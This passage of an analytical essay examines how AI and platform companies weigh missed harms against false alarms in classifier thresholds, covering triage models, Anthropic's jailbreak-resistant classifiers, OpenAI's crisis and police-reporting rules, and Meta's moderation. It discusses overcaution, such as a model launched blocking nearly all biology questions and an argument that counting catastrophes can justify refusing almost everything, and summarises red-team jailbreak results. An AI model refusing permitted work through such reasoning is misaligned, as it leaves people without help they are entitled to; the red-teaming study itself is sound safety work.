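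These calculations also assume that the company chose its threshold by weighing harms, but it may have chosen it because it has too few reviewers. The Pulitzer Center describes the group that reads disturbing ChatGPT messages as tiny and unable to keep up. If a company raised its threshold because the review queue was full, an outsider would wrongly conclude that k had fallen.

Because k is B/H, a company that considers the harm serious can still have a low k if it expects acting to do little good. For example, it might consider every suicide a catastrophe and still set a high threshold for showing a helpline number, because it doubts that the number would prevent one.

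### The ratios hidden in language models' decisions

Language models are easier to study than companies, because researchers can ask a model as many questions as they like. Yamin and colleagues studied emergency triage using 1,248 versions of patient cases written by doctors. They asked a model how likely each patient was to need emergency care, without mentioning how bad either kind of error would be, and asked it in a separate query what the patient should do. They then found the probability threshold that best explained which patients the model sent to hospital, given the probabilities it had stated. A model that refers patients when it puts the chance at 10% or more acts as if a missed emergency were nine times as bad as a needless referral.

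By default, the six models treated a missed emergency as worse than a needless referral. The ratio of the two costs, k, varied widely between models and changed across the three levels of reasoning tested. A hospital that switched models, or raised its model's reasoning level, could therefore change k without knowing it.

The researchers were following up an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service. It had recognised only 48% of clear emergencies and needlessly referred about 10% of the other patients. The other models in the new study caught between 94% and 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. All the models ranked patients well by risk, giving a random emergency a higher probability than a random non-emergency at least 95% of the time. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of ChatGPT Health's poor result to how it weighed missed emergencies against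 needless referrals, rather than to a lack of medical knowledge.

The test contained 64 emergencies and 512 other cases. A model with the worst figure from each range, a catch rate of 94% and a false-alarm rate of 28%, would catch about 29 more emergencies than ChatGPT Health and make about 92 more needless referrals, or roughly three for each extra emergency caught. Anyone with a k above three should prefer that model. But one in nine test cases was an emergency, probably a far higher share than among the service's real users. If only one user in 100 had an emergency, the model would make about 39 more needless referrals for each extra emergency caught.

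Values alone may not explain the result. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind the service, that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless referral, it caught roughly 50% more emergencies than the service had, without more false alarms. Moving a threshold normally reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so this improvement suggests that the service was also making inconsistent decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions and safeguards it added to the model, and the researchers could not reproduce them.

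Recovered ratios also depend on the model's own probabilities, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. Suppose a model refers every patient it estimates has at least a 10% chance of an emergency, but 30% of the patients it puts at 10% really have one. The recovered k is 9, but the k based on those patients' actual outcomes is about 2.3. Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital choose the ratio it wants, then use a sample of its own reviewed cases to find the threshold that best achieves it.

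### Anthropic's weapons classifiers

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives results for two generations of filters meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers train these filters on examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, from 86% to 4.4%, but it also refused an extra 0.38% of harmless queries. During a month on real traffic, the second generation refused 0.05%.

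*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the newer system, describes the second figure slightly differently. It gives 0.05% as the share of traffic that the system flagged in a "shadow deployment", which normally means running a system on real traffic without letting it act. If that is what it means here, the figure may include some real attacks, and the system would not have refused anyone's harmless questions.

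Anthropic doesn't estimate how common real attacks are, so we can use the 0.05% to set a lower limit on k only by guessing how many attacks the system stops. At that rate, it raises about 500 false alarms per million conversations. If it stops ten attacks in those conversations, k must be above about 50 for the system to be worth using. If it stops only one, k must be above about 500.

Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several test systems so that each refused or flagged 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of people's chats with AI. Using the same rate for every system makes it fair to compare how well they resist attack. The rate is also a limit on false alarms, like the 1% limit on needless readings of private chats, and is not calculated from harms. To find the limit's shadow price, an outsider would need to know how many more attacks the same classifier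 would stop at 0.2%.

The newer design also shows why one company can have several values of k. A classifier that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. In one version, the first classifier passed on about 10% of all traffic. Refusing that much traffic would be intolerable, but a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing, so the company can set the threshold much lower.

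The closest thing to a published figure for misses comes from paying people to attack the systems. Each attacker looked for a strategy that would extract dangerous information on eight questions. The researchers counted a strategy as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five questions.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 1,000 attempts |
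|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cheap screening, then a better classifier | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Final system, which also monitors the model's internal activity | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

This measure counts successful strategies rather than harmful answers, so it isn't a miss rate. A strategy that thousands of people could copy counts once, and one that gets answers to only three questions isn't counted. The counts are also so small that, if the final system were no more secure than the oldest one in the table, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability about 12% of the time, assuming independent attempts. The evidence that false alarms fell is therefore much stronger than the evidence that misses fell.

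If both error rates did fall, we can't infer anything about k from the change, because a system that refuses fewer harmless queries and stops more attacks is better whatever the cost of each mistake.

### A better classifier or a changed price?

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. It explains that misuse could be catastrophic and that it expected many false alarms. It also describes a "safety margin" of requests that it blocks even though they are very likely benign. "Very likely" is too vague to determine k, which is at least 99 if the phrase means 99% and at least 9,999 if it means 99.99%.

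A high k would be easier to defend here than for a classifier that bans people, because a blocked user still gets an answer from Opus 5, a capable but less powerful model. The harm of a false alarm is how much worse that answer is than the one the stronger model would have given. That difference may be small for a student but large for a researcher who needs the stronger model.

Anthropic says the alternative to launching was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards, which would have denied access to everyone, including people with no interest in biology. The decision to launch therefore shows that the company preferred blocking biology questions to delaying the model. Because the company wasn't choosing between two thresholds on a finished classifier, we can't infer how many blocked questions it would accept to prevent one misuse.

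In the weeks after the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. It announced the update in August, when it reported that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. Several different changes could have produced that number. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 biology questions are dangerous, and compare three invented results:

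| Classifier | Fallbacks | Dangerous questions missed |
|---|---|---|
| At launch | 90,000 | 1 |
| Retrained, with a cautious threshold | 30,000 | 1 |
| Retrained, with a less cautious threshold | 13,500 | 5 |

Moving from the first row to the second avoids 60,000 false alarms without any more misses. Any company would make that change, so it doesn't show how a company weighs misses against false alarms. Moving from the second row to the third avoids about 16,500 more false alarms but adds four misses, which makes sense only if k is below about 4,100. Users would notice only the total 85% fall in false alarms. If the retrained classifier could reach 13,500 fallbacks while still missing only one dangerous question, the whole improvement would come from being better at telling dangerous questions from harmless ones.

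Anthropic attributes the change mainly to the classifier getting better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, which have both beneficial and dangerous applications. That fits the theory. If k stays the same, so does the probability at which the system should act, but a better classifier gives fewer harmless questions a probability that high. Rewriting the rules may have had a separate effect. If a topic no longer counts as dangerous, a fallback that used to be correct becomes a false alarm, even if the question and the classifier's skill stay the same.

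The company says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research questions. It gives no miss rate for either version, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% came from accepting more risk. It also doesn't say how many fallbacks there were originally or what share were false alarms.

Fable 5 still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, which makes it unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic plans to give trusted researchers access to these areas. That would not require a lower k, because a question about a virus is less likely to be dangerous when it comes from a verified virologist. Anthropic also accepted more false alarms in order to replace Fable 5's hidden restriction with a visible one, so a high rate of false alarms can have causes other than fear of misuse.

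### How many ChatGPT users are in crisis?

OpenAI publishes something that Anthropic doesn't, which is an estimate of how common the harm is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including less explicit suicidal thoughts |
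| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

A rate of 0.15% means 150,000 people for every 100 million weekly users. OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially, because small measurement differences matter a great deal when something is so rare.

Suppose OpenAI counted everyone its system flagged for suicidal planning, and the system catches 80% of real cases. If it never raises a false alarm, the true share of users is about 0.19%. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users, the true share is about 0.06%, and most of the people it flagged were not planning suicide. OpenAI doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for such errors. In the million-conversation example, a threefold error in prevalence would move the boundaries between the settings by a factor of three.

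OpenAI discusses detection errors only in a footnote. "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives," it says, comparing the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It estimates that the same proportion of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. If a detector caught 99% of those messages and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 100 false alarms for each correct flag. OpenAI gives no error rates of its own, so readers can't tell how many false alarms it accepts for each correct flag.

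Most of OpenAI's other figures concern how ChatGPT replies, not whether a detector notices a crisis. The company estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's guidelines by 65% to 80% across several kinds of mental health conversation. On deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, automated tests rated 91% of the new model's replies satisfactory, up from 77%. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so even what counts as an unsatisfactory reply is uncertain.

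OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a later update that lets ChatGPT use brief notes about warning signs in a user's earlier chats. The update improved "safe-response performance" by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative increase, the share of safe replies could have risen from 40% to 60%, cutting unsafe replies by a third, or from 60% to 90%, cutting them by three-quarters.

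The same update included a rough check for harm to other users. In everyday chats, people had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. This suggests the notes don't make everyday replies worse, but it doesn't measure the intrusion of keeping notes about a user's possible suicidal thoughts. OpenAI says it limits that intrusion by keeping the notes only for a short time and using them only for serious safety concerns.

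### When OpenAI calls the police

OpenAI says it may notify the parents of a teenager with a linked account when its system and reviewers detect "possible signs of acute distress", but it notifies the police only when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible" risk to others. These different standards suggest that the company considers a needless message to a parent much less harmful than a needless report to the police, though it gives no probability for either standard.

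The rule for police reports is hard to explain as a cost ratio. If "credible" meant at least a 10% chance of an attack, k would be 9, so failing to report a planned attack would be only nine times as bad as making a needless report. Few people would accept that ratio for a mass shooting. OpenAI may think that reports rarely prevent attacks, which would make B small. More probably, OpenAI chose the rule as a standard of suspicion and didn't derive it from costs.

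OpenAI applied this rule to the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge killings. Its vice president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers 16 days after the killings that the company had banned the account in June 2025 but had not reported it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

Requiring an attack to be imminent makes some sense if the company can wait for better evidence. But banning Van Rootselaar's account made waiting less useful, because OpenAI could no longer watch it. The company discovered a second account only after the killer's name became public.

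OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible. It may now report a user who hasn't discussed the target, method and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that the company would report the June 2025 account under these rules. The work with experts had begun several months before the letter, so the revision started before the shooting. O'Leary didn't say whether anyone had re-examined accounts banned under the old rules.

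As with Fable 5, the change could reflect better judgement or a different k. People planning violence may not describe their plans in full to a chatbot, so a missing target or date was never strong evidence that a user was harmless. If OpenAI now recognises this, it will give the same chats a higher probability of violence and report more of them with the same k. It may also have decided to report people at a lower probability than before. We can't tell which explanation is right just from knowing that OpenAI would now report one account it previously would not have.

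The chats themselves might help, but OpenAI has not made them public. Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026) reports that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained while announcing a lawsuit against OpenAI that the company wouldn't give the chats to the province. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) says the suit accuses chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders of overruling safety staff who wanted to contact the police. The province wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles such conversations.

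Lawsuits like this make a miss more expensive for the company. Users whose chats OpenAI needlessly sends to the police may never find out, so they are less likely to sue. A company that minimised its own costs would therefore report more people than one that considered the harm to everyone.

The Canadian law professor Michael Geist raises a similar worry in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. He argues that making chatbot companies report more users would encourage them to watch everyone more closely, and could expose innocent people to police investigations "or worse". The same standard might then spread to emails, text messages and documents stored online. Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting the user would have been better than only banning them, but thinks we should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it.

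A supporter of wider reporting can reply that much of the intrusion has already happened. By the time staff consider calling the police, they have read the chat and believe it may be dangerous, so not reporting it protects only the user's remaining privacy. This argument is fair for chats that staff already review in depth, but weaker if vaguer criteria lead the company to flag and read more chats. A police report can also harm the user much more than having staff read the chat.

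A case in Brazil gives some idea of that harm. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a 36-year-old farmer whom the authorities accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He spent 54 days in custody, and after his release he had to wear an electronic bracelet and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he is innocent and that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy if the accusation is true, but if it is false, the man lost almost two months of freedom because of a false alarm.

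OpenAI cites this case as evidence that its reports help to disrupt violent plots. But as Rijo points out, it hasn't said how many of the more than 200 reports it made in the third quarter of 2026 led to arrests or charges. If two of 200 reports each prevented an attack and the rest concerned harmless people, the policy would be worthwhile only if k were above 99. If 50 did, k would only need to be above 3.

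Geist wants companies to publish their standards for reporting users, along with yearly totals. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but Rijo notes that it hasn't committed to any particular measures. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* does list 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. Those reports reveal little about OpenAI's own values, because American law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they find.

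Outsiders couldn't infer k for police reports from totals alone either. The most useful evidence would come from users whom OpenAI almost reported. If the company banned 1,000 people who fell just short of the standard for reporting, and two of them later attacked somebody, an outsider could begin to estimate what a lower standard would have achieved. Collecting that evidence would require tracing banned users, which would intrude on their privacy again.

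### Meta's higher bar for removing posts

Meta has been more open than the AI companies about changing how it weighs mistaken removals against missed violations. In January 2025 it announced that it would require much higher confidence before its systems removed a post, and that it would rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. For the posts affected, a higher threshold means a lower k.

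In early results, the change seemed to have done little harm. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports Meta's statement that it had halved its mistakes while the prevalence of most harmful content stayed about the same. But the prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% at the end of 2024 to 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed this rise partly to people sharing more of such content and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

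In Meta's reports, prevalence means the share of views that go to violating content. It counts views of content the filters missed, so it is closer to a measure of misses than to prevalence in the sense used so far. The rise amounts to 200 to 300 more views of violent content per million views. To infer k, we would need to know how many of those views resulted from the higher threshold and how many wrongful removals it prevented. Meta didn't separate the two causes of the rise, and we can't calculate how many wrongful removals were prevented from a halving of mistakes without knowing how many there were before.

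Later in 2025 Meta began to publish its precision, the share of removed posts that had broken its rules. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, a rate that would allow up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

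These are the most informative error figures that any of the three companies has published, but they are consistent with a wide range of values for k. Suppose Facebook removes two kinds of posts. Nine-tenths of them have a 99% chance of breaking the rules, and the remaining tenth have only a 19% chance. Precision is then 91%, and removing the second kind makes sense only if k is at least about 4. If every removed post had a 91% chance of breaking the rules, precision would be the same, but k could be as low as 0.1.

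The average also combines policies on subjects from nudity to terrorism, which should have very different thresholds. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label samples of removed content as violating or not, so precision measures agreement with Meta's rules. But a post can break a rule without hurting anyone, and removing a mild insult and removing a death threat count equally as correct removals.

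We also can't use the trend in harmful content to work out what happened to k. By the second quarter of 2026, violent and graphic content made up 0.20–0.21% of views on Facebook, about three times its share at the end of 2024. Meta attributes the latest increase to world events, and an earlier one largely to changes in how reviewers label the samples. The next figures may be even harder to compare, because Meta announces in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it is starting to use AI to measure prevalence.

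Meta could reveal its implied k for each policy by labeling 1,000 removed posts that scored just above the threshold, instead of sampling from all removed posts as it does now. If 300 of those turned out to be harmless, k for that policy would be about 0.43. Publishing the result wouldn't show anyone how to word a post to get past the filter. Anthropic and OpenAI could do the same with conversations that their classifiers only just flagged, but someone would have to read those conversations, and the companies would need to take that intrusion into account.

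## What if valuations conflict, or many small harms stand against one grave harm?

Even if Meta published its k for every policy, people would disagree about whether the figures were right. Suppose the chatbot service that screens a million conversations a day asks three people how many needless messages about crisis support would be as bad as missing one person in distress. They answer 5, 20 and 500. All three understood the question, so the service has no good reason to discard any answer.

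### Averages and medians

The average answer is 175, which gives a threshold of 1/176, or 0.6%. At that threshold, the service would choose setting A, which catches the most distressed users. The median is 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%, and the service would then choose setting C, which raises the fewest false alarms.

The average also depends on how the service words the question. If it asks how bad a needless message is as a fraction of a missed crisis, the same people will say 0.2, 0.05 and 0.002. Those average 0.084, which makes a miss only about 12 times as bad as a false alarm. The geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers multiplied together, gives a k of about 37 with either wording and leads to setting B. The service could therefore justify any of the three settings from the same three opinions, depending on the wording and the type of average it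 uses.

The median doesn't depend on the wording, and nobody can move it by exaggerating. If the third person said 5,000, the average would rise to 1,675 and the median would still be 20. The median is also likely to win a majority vote, as with willingness to pay. But it doesn't reflect how far the third person's answer is from the others, and she may know something about suicide that they don't.

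If people are reporting how much each mistake would hurt them, the service should average the harm of a miss and the harm of a false alarm separately, in the same unit, and then divide one average by the other. That minimises the total harm. If they are giving opinions about harm to other people, the median is safer, because the most extreme opinion has the most influence on an average.

### Choosing whose answers count

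The result of either method depends on who answers. If the service also asks two helpline volunteers and both say 500, the median rises from 20 to 500.

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for choosing explicitly whose labels a classifier follows. Developers usually pay several people to label each comment and train the classifier on the majority's answer, which overrides minorities even when the comment is about them. Jury learning instead predicts how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer specifies a jury, such as six men and six women divided equally between four ethnic groups, and the system repeatedly draws annotators who fit and combines their predicted labels. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

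In one study, 18 moderators of online communities chose juries for a classifier of toxic comments. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white people among the dataset's annotators, and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions were better. The juries were also chosen by moderators rather than by the people who receive the abuse.

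A juror's label also mixes a judgement about whether a comment is harmful with one about how cautious platforms should be. One juror may call a comment toxic because she is sure it is harmful, and another because he thinks platforms should remove even doubtful comments. So if 58% of a jury would call a comment toxic, that doesn't mean it has a 58% chance of being harmful. An operator who treats the share as a probability and then applies a k of 20 counts the second juror's caution twice.

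### Thresholds by region or by user

Since countries rank harms so differently, a platform could give each its own threshold. This is easiest for private chats, where most of the consequences are in one place, whereas public posts cross borders. Suppose a classifier gives a score of 0.3 to a post attacking a woman in a country with a threshold of 0.1. The platform can hide the post there, but people in a country with a threshold of 0.5 can still read it and join in the attack. A country's median answer may also reflect its majority's indifference to a minority, in which case that minority would be least protected in the countries where hostility to it is most common.

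If both mistakes affect only the user, the service can let each user choose a setting instead of combining their answers. The first two respondents can then have setting C and the third can have A. The service still has to choose a default for people who never open the settings, and a user who turned off crisis messages while she was well may need them later.

User choice fails when the harm falls on someone else. A man who sends threats would set k to zero, as would anyone using a chatbot to plan an attack. Letting the target choose instead only partly solves the problem. If her filter hides a post containing her address, strangers can still see it, and one might come to her home.

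### Does the disagreement affect the choice?

Before trying to settle a dispute about k, an operator can check whether it matters. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced for medical tests in 2006, calculates how much good a classifier does at each value of k that somebody might hold. The formula is

net benefit = correct flags/n − (false alarms/n) × t/(1 − t),

where n is the number of items and t is the threshold. Since t/(1 − t) is 1/k, each false alarm cancels out 1/k of a correct flag. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare this to a wine importer's profit, with k setting the exchange rate between income and spending.

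The table gives the net benefit per million conversations for the chatbot service. Never interrupting anyone has a net benefit of zero.

| k | Setting A | Setting B | Setting C | Interrupt everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −8,180 | −596 | 800 | −197,600 |
| 20 | −695 | 901 | 950 | −47,900 |
| 50 | 802 | 1,200 | 980 | −17,960 |
| 500 | 1,700 | 1,380 | 998 | 4 |

At a k of 20, setting C does as much good as catching 950 distressed people with no false alarms. Someone with a k of 5 would rather switch the classifier off than use setting B. The three respondents therefore disagree about which setting to use.

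People who disagree about k may still agree about which classifier to buy, because one that catches more people with no more false alarms has a higher net benefit at every k. If two classifiers' net-benefit curves cross, the disagreement affects the choice only if they cross within the range of k that people hold.

Vickers and colleagues give an example in which 10% of men with a raised blood marker have aggressive prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer accepts nine unneeded biopsies per cancer found, which is a threshold of 10% (k = 9). Using a prediction model is better than giving everybody a biopsy unless the threshold is below 2% or 3% (k above roughly 30 to 50). They consider such a low threshold hard to justify for a painful procedure that can cause sepsis, so doctors with different views can all use the model.

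Choosing the range is itself a value judgement. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compares classifiers that screen for opioid misuse at thresholds from 0.05 to 0.50. Those thresholds cover only values of k from 1 to 19, so they would exclude two of the chatbot service's three respondents.

Some familiar scores cover too wide a range of thresholds. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a classifier's probabilities and what actually happened. Flores and colleagues explain that this equals averaging the harm from errors over every threshold from 0 to 1. Half of those thresholds suit only people who think a false alarm is worse than a miss, and only about 16% lie between the lowest and highest thresholds the three respondents want. Flores and colleagues propose a version that averages over a chosen range instead.

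Decision curve analysis can also count the harm of screening itself. Vickers and colleagues suggest asking how many people you would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer for scanning private chats is 10,000, the service should subtract 100 from the net benefit of settings A, B and C. If the answer is below 500, it shouldn't scan chats even with a perfect classifier, because only one conversation in 500 involves distress.

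### Minimax regret

When people can't agree on a range for k, an operator can look for a setting that nobody will consider a terrible mistake. A setting's regret is the extra harm it does compared with the best setting for a given k, and minimax regret picks the setting whose largest regret is smallest. For each respondent, the table shows each setting's total harm divided by the lowest total that any setting could achieve.

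| Setting | k = 5 | k = 20 | k = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.5 | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.2 | 1.05 | 2.1 |
| C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.3 |

B is the compromise, because nobody thinks it does more than 2.2 times as much harm as their own favourite. However, regret usually means the difference between two totals, not their ratio, and the result then depends on the unit. The rule gives A if the service measures regret in needless messages, and C if it uses missed crises. If the dispute is narrower, with k between 15 and 150, all three calculations give B.

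A related rule minimises the largest total cost. *Minimax Classifier for Uncertain Costs* (2012) develops it for cases where people propose several sets of costs, and proves that the solution depends on at most two of those sets. With the three respondents' answers, this rule picks A only because the person who said 500 has the largest totals. Under minimax regret, the person in the middle also has no influence, because the largest regret always occurs at the lowest or highest k.

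If k could take any value, and the harms of a miss and a false alarm are scaled to add up to 1, a setting's regret is largest when only misses matter or only false alarms do. That regret equals its number of misses or its number of false alarms, whichever is greater. The rule therefore picks C, which has 1,000 misses and 998 false alarms. It would still pick C if every false alarm sent the police to someone's door, so it is a poor substitute for finding out how harmful the mistakes are.

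Minimax regret may be more useful when the probabilities are uncertain. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) notes that the usual threshold is best if the probabilities are known, but may do badly if a planner must estimate them from data. It therefore chooses the prediction method and the threshold together. A service with little data on distress may have reason to move its threshold even if everyone agrees on k.

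### Can enough refusals outweigh a death?

Every method described so far adds up harms across people. If a death is a million times as bad as a needless refusal, two million refusals are worse than one death, and a company minimising the total should let somebody die to avoid them. Rating a death a billion times as bad only raises the number of refusals needed.

T. M. Scanlon rejected this kind of sum in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), using a case that Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is getting extremely painful shocks, but his injury won't get worse if he waits. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Scanlon thought we should rescue him at once, however many people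 are watching, because we have to justify our choice to each person separately and no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones would suffer.

Bertram doubted that most people would agree. One of his readers suggested that those who do agree may think Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only miss a benefit. That distinction would matter for refusals, which often only withhold a benefit.

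The main objection to Scanlon's approach is that numbers seem to matter when the harms are similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lifeguard who can save either five swimmers or one. Comparing the swimmers one at a time produces a tie, which suggests tossing a coin. Some of Scanlon's defenders reply that the extra swimmers break the tie. This reply doesn't help with a case from Derek Parfit, in which one person faces a hundred years of agony and a million others each face a hundred years minus a day. The one person has the strongest individual complaint, but it is hard to believe that we should help her instead of the million.

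Norcross (1997) argues in *Comparing Harms* that enough headaches can outweigh a death. Some number of sprained ankles is worse than one broken ankle, and some number of headaches is worse than one sprain. If every step from death down to headaches works like this, and "worse than" carries over from each step to the next, some number of headaches is worse than a death. Someone could reject one of these steps by saying that death is worse than any number of lesser injuries, but they would then have to accept that one death is worse than severely mutilating everybody else in the universe.

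Norcross also points out that most people accept this kind of trade-off on the roads. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour would save many American lives, and the main benefit of driving faster is convenience, yet few people think the government is obliged to impose one. One objection is that drivers accept the risk for their own benefit, but Norcross answers that children have no say and that exhaust fumes kill people who never drive. Similarly, many victims of a threat that a classifier misses never chose to use the AI service.

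A later paper, *Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross, 1998), reaches the same conclusion by comparing risks. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five of them would probably die. But it is better for five million people to run that risk than for each to have a day-long headache. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches.

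The main objection to adding up harms like this is that nobody suffers the total. If five million people each have a headache, none of them suffers anything comparable to dying.

### Counting only comparable harms

Many philosophers want a position in between. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) proposes adding up people's claims to help, but counting a claim only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest competing claim. Saving many people from being permanently bedridden can then outweigh saving one life, but sparing any number of people a very minor harm cannot. *On Limited Aggregation* explains that a claim is stronger the more the help would improve someone's life and the worse off that person is. *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize* (Voorhoeve, 2015) proposes counting a claim only if we could sympathise with someone who put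 their own claim ahead of the strongest rival one.

This view can rank options in a circle. *A new puzzle for limited aggregation* (Kowalczyk, 2024) describes three islands. On the first, one person will die; on the second, 1,000 people will each lose an arm; and on the third, a million people will each lose a finger. Limited aggregation may favour saving the arms over the life, the fingers over the arms, and the life over the fingers. A company comparing three threshold settings in this way could find that each is worse than one of the others.

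The more serious objection for classifiers is Joe Horton's, which Wu sets out and answers in *Aggregation and Reductio*. It involves a corridor with an enormous number of buttons. Each button cures one person's headache and gives another person a ticket in a lottery whose winner will die. Pressing one button seems fine, because we run similar risks when we drive to fetch someone an aspirin. But pressing all of them kills a person to cure headaches, which limited aggregation forbids. A chatbot that answers millions of borderline questions is similar, since each answer helps one user a little and adds a tiny risk of death.

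Wu replies that a series of permissible choices can add up to something impermissible, and that this happens with ordinary preferences too. Suppose you can't rank coffee and tea, even when one of them comes with an extra dollar. You may reasonably choose tea over coffee plus a dollar on Monday, and coffee over tea plus a dollar on Tuesday. You have then had one of each, but you could have had the same drinks and two more dollars. This reply is less useful to a company, because setting a threshold is a single decision about the whole series.

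Splitting up the decision can also change the answer. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* accepts that two groups who would each win separately may lose when we combine them, but doesn't consider this devastating. A company that used limited aggregation might therefore get one result by setting thresholds topic by topic and the opposite result by setting them all together.

These disputes matter less when refusals also do serious harm. Suppose that blocking a medical topic causes ten million trivial refusals and causes 100 people a loss a tenth as bad as death. If a death is a million times as bad as a trivial refusal, the trivial refusals together are as bad as ten deaths, and so are the serious losses. Someone who adds up all the harms would block the topic only if that saved more than 20 lives. Someone who counts only harms comparable to death would require more than ten, and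 someone who compares individuals one at a time would block it to save one. The company should therefore find out which refusals do serious harm before it argues about the rest.

### Rare catastrophes

Adding up harms can also justify refusing almost everything. Suppose the worst possible result of answering a biology question is a pandemic that kills a million people, and each death is as bad as a million needless refusals. The pandemic is then as bad as a trillion needless refusals, so the company should refuse any question with more than a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing it. If users ask ten million biology questions a year, the company should block the whole subject even if answering them all would cause a pandemic only once in 100,000 years.

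Nobody can calibrate a classifier for probabilities as small as one in a trillion. Even after three trillion questions without a disaster, we could only just be 95% confident that the true rate was below that. The threshold would depend on guesses about the probability of a disaster and the number of deaths.

The company could limit the influence of such guesses by capping the harm it counts for any single event, for example at 1,000 deaths. That would lower k to a billion, and the company would block biology questions only if answering them would cause a disaster more than once a century. Without a cap, whoever imagines the largest disaster effectively sets the threshold, and distress, trust and privacy no longer affect it. Philosophers call it "fanaticism" when tiny probabilities dominate a decision in this way.

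But if a catastrophe would kill a million people, a cap of 1,000 deaths ignores the other 999,000. *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms* (Francis, 2024) describes a choice between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a one-in-10,000 chance that eight million New Yorkers will be killed. Removing the risk saves 800 people on average, but with the cap it would count as preventing only a tenth of a death. The two standard ways of applying limited aggregation to risk favour the Texans, but Francis argues for protecting the New Yorkers. Governments face similar choices when they divide money between medical care now and preparing for an unlikely pandemic.

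Ignoring very small probabilities is a problem when the risks add up across many questions. A company might receive ten million questions a year, each with a one-in-100-million chance of causing a disaster. If it ignores any probability below one in a million, it will answer them all and can expect about one disaster a decade. Any cut-off of this kind should apply to the total risk over a year, not to each question.

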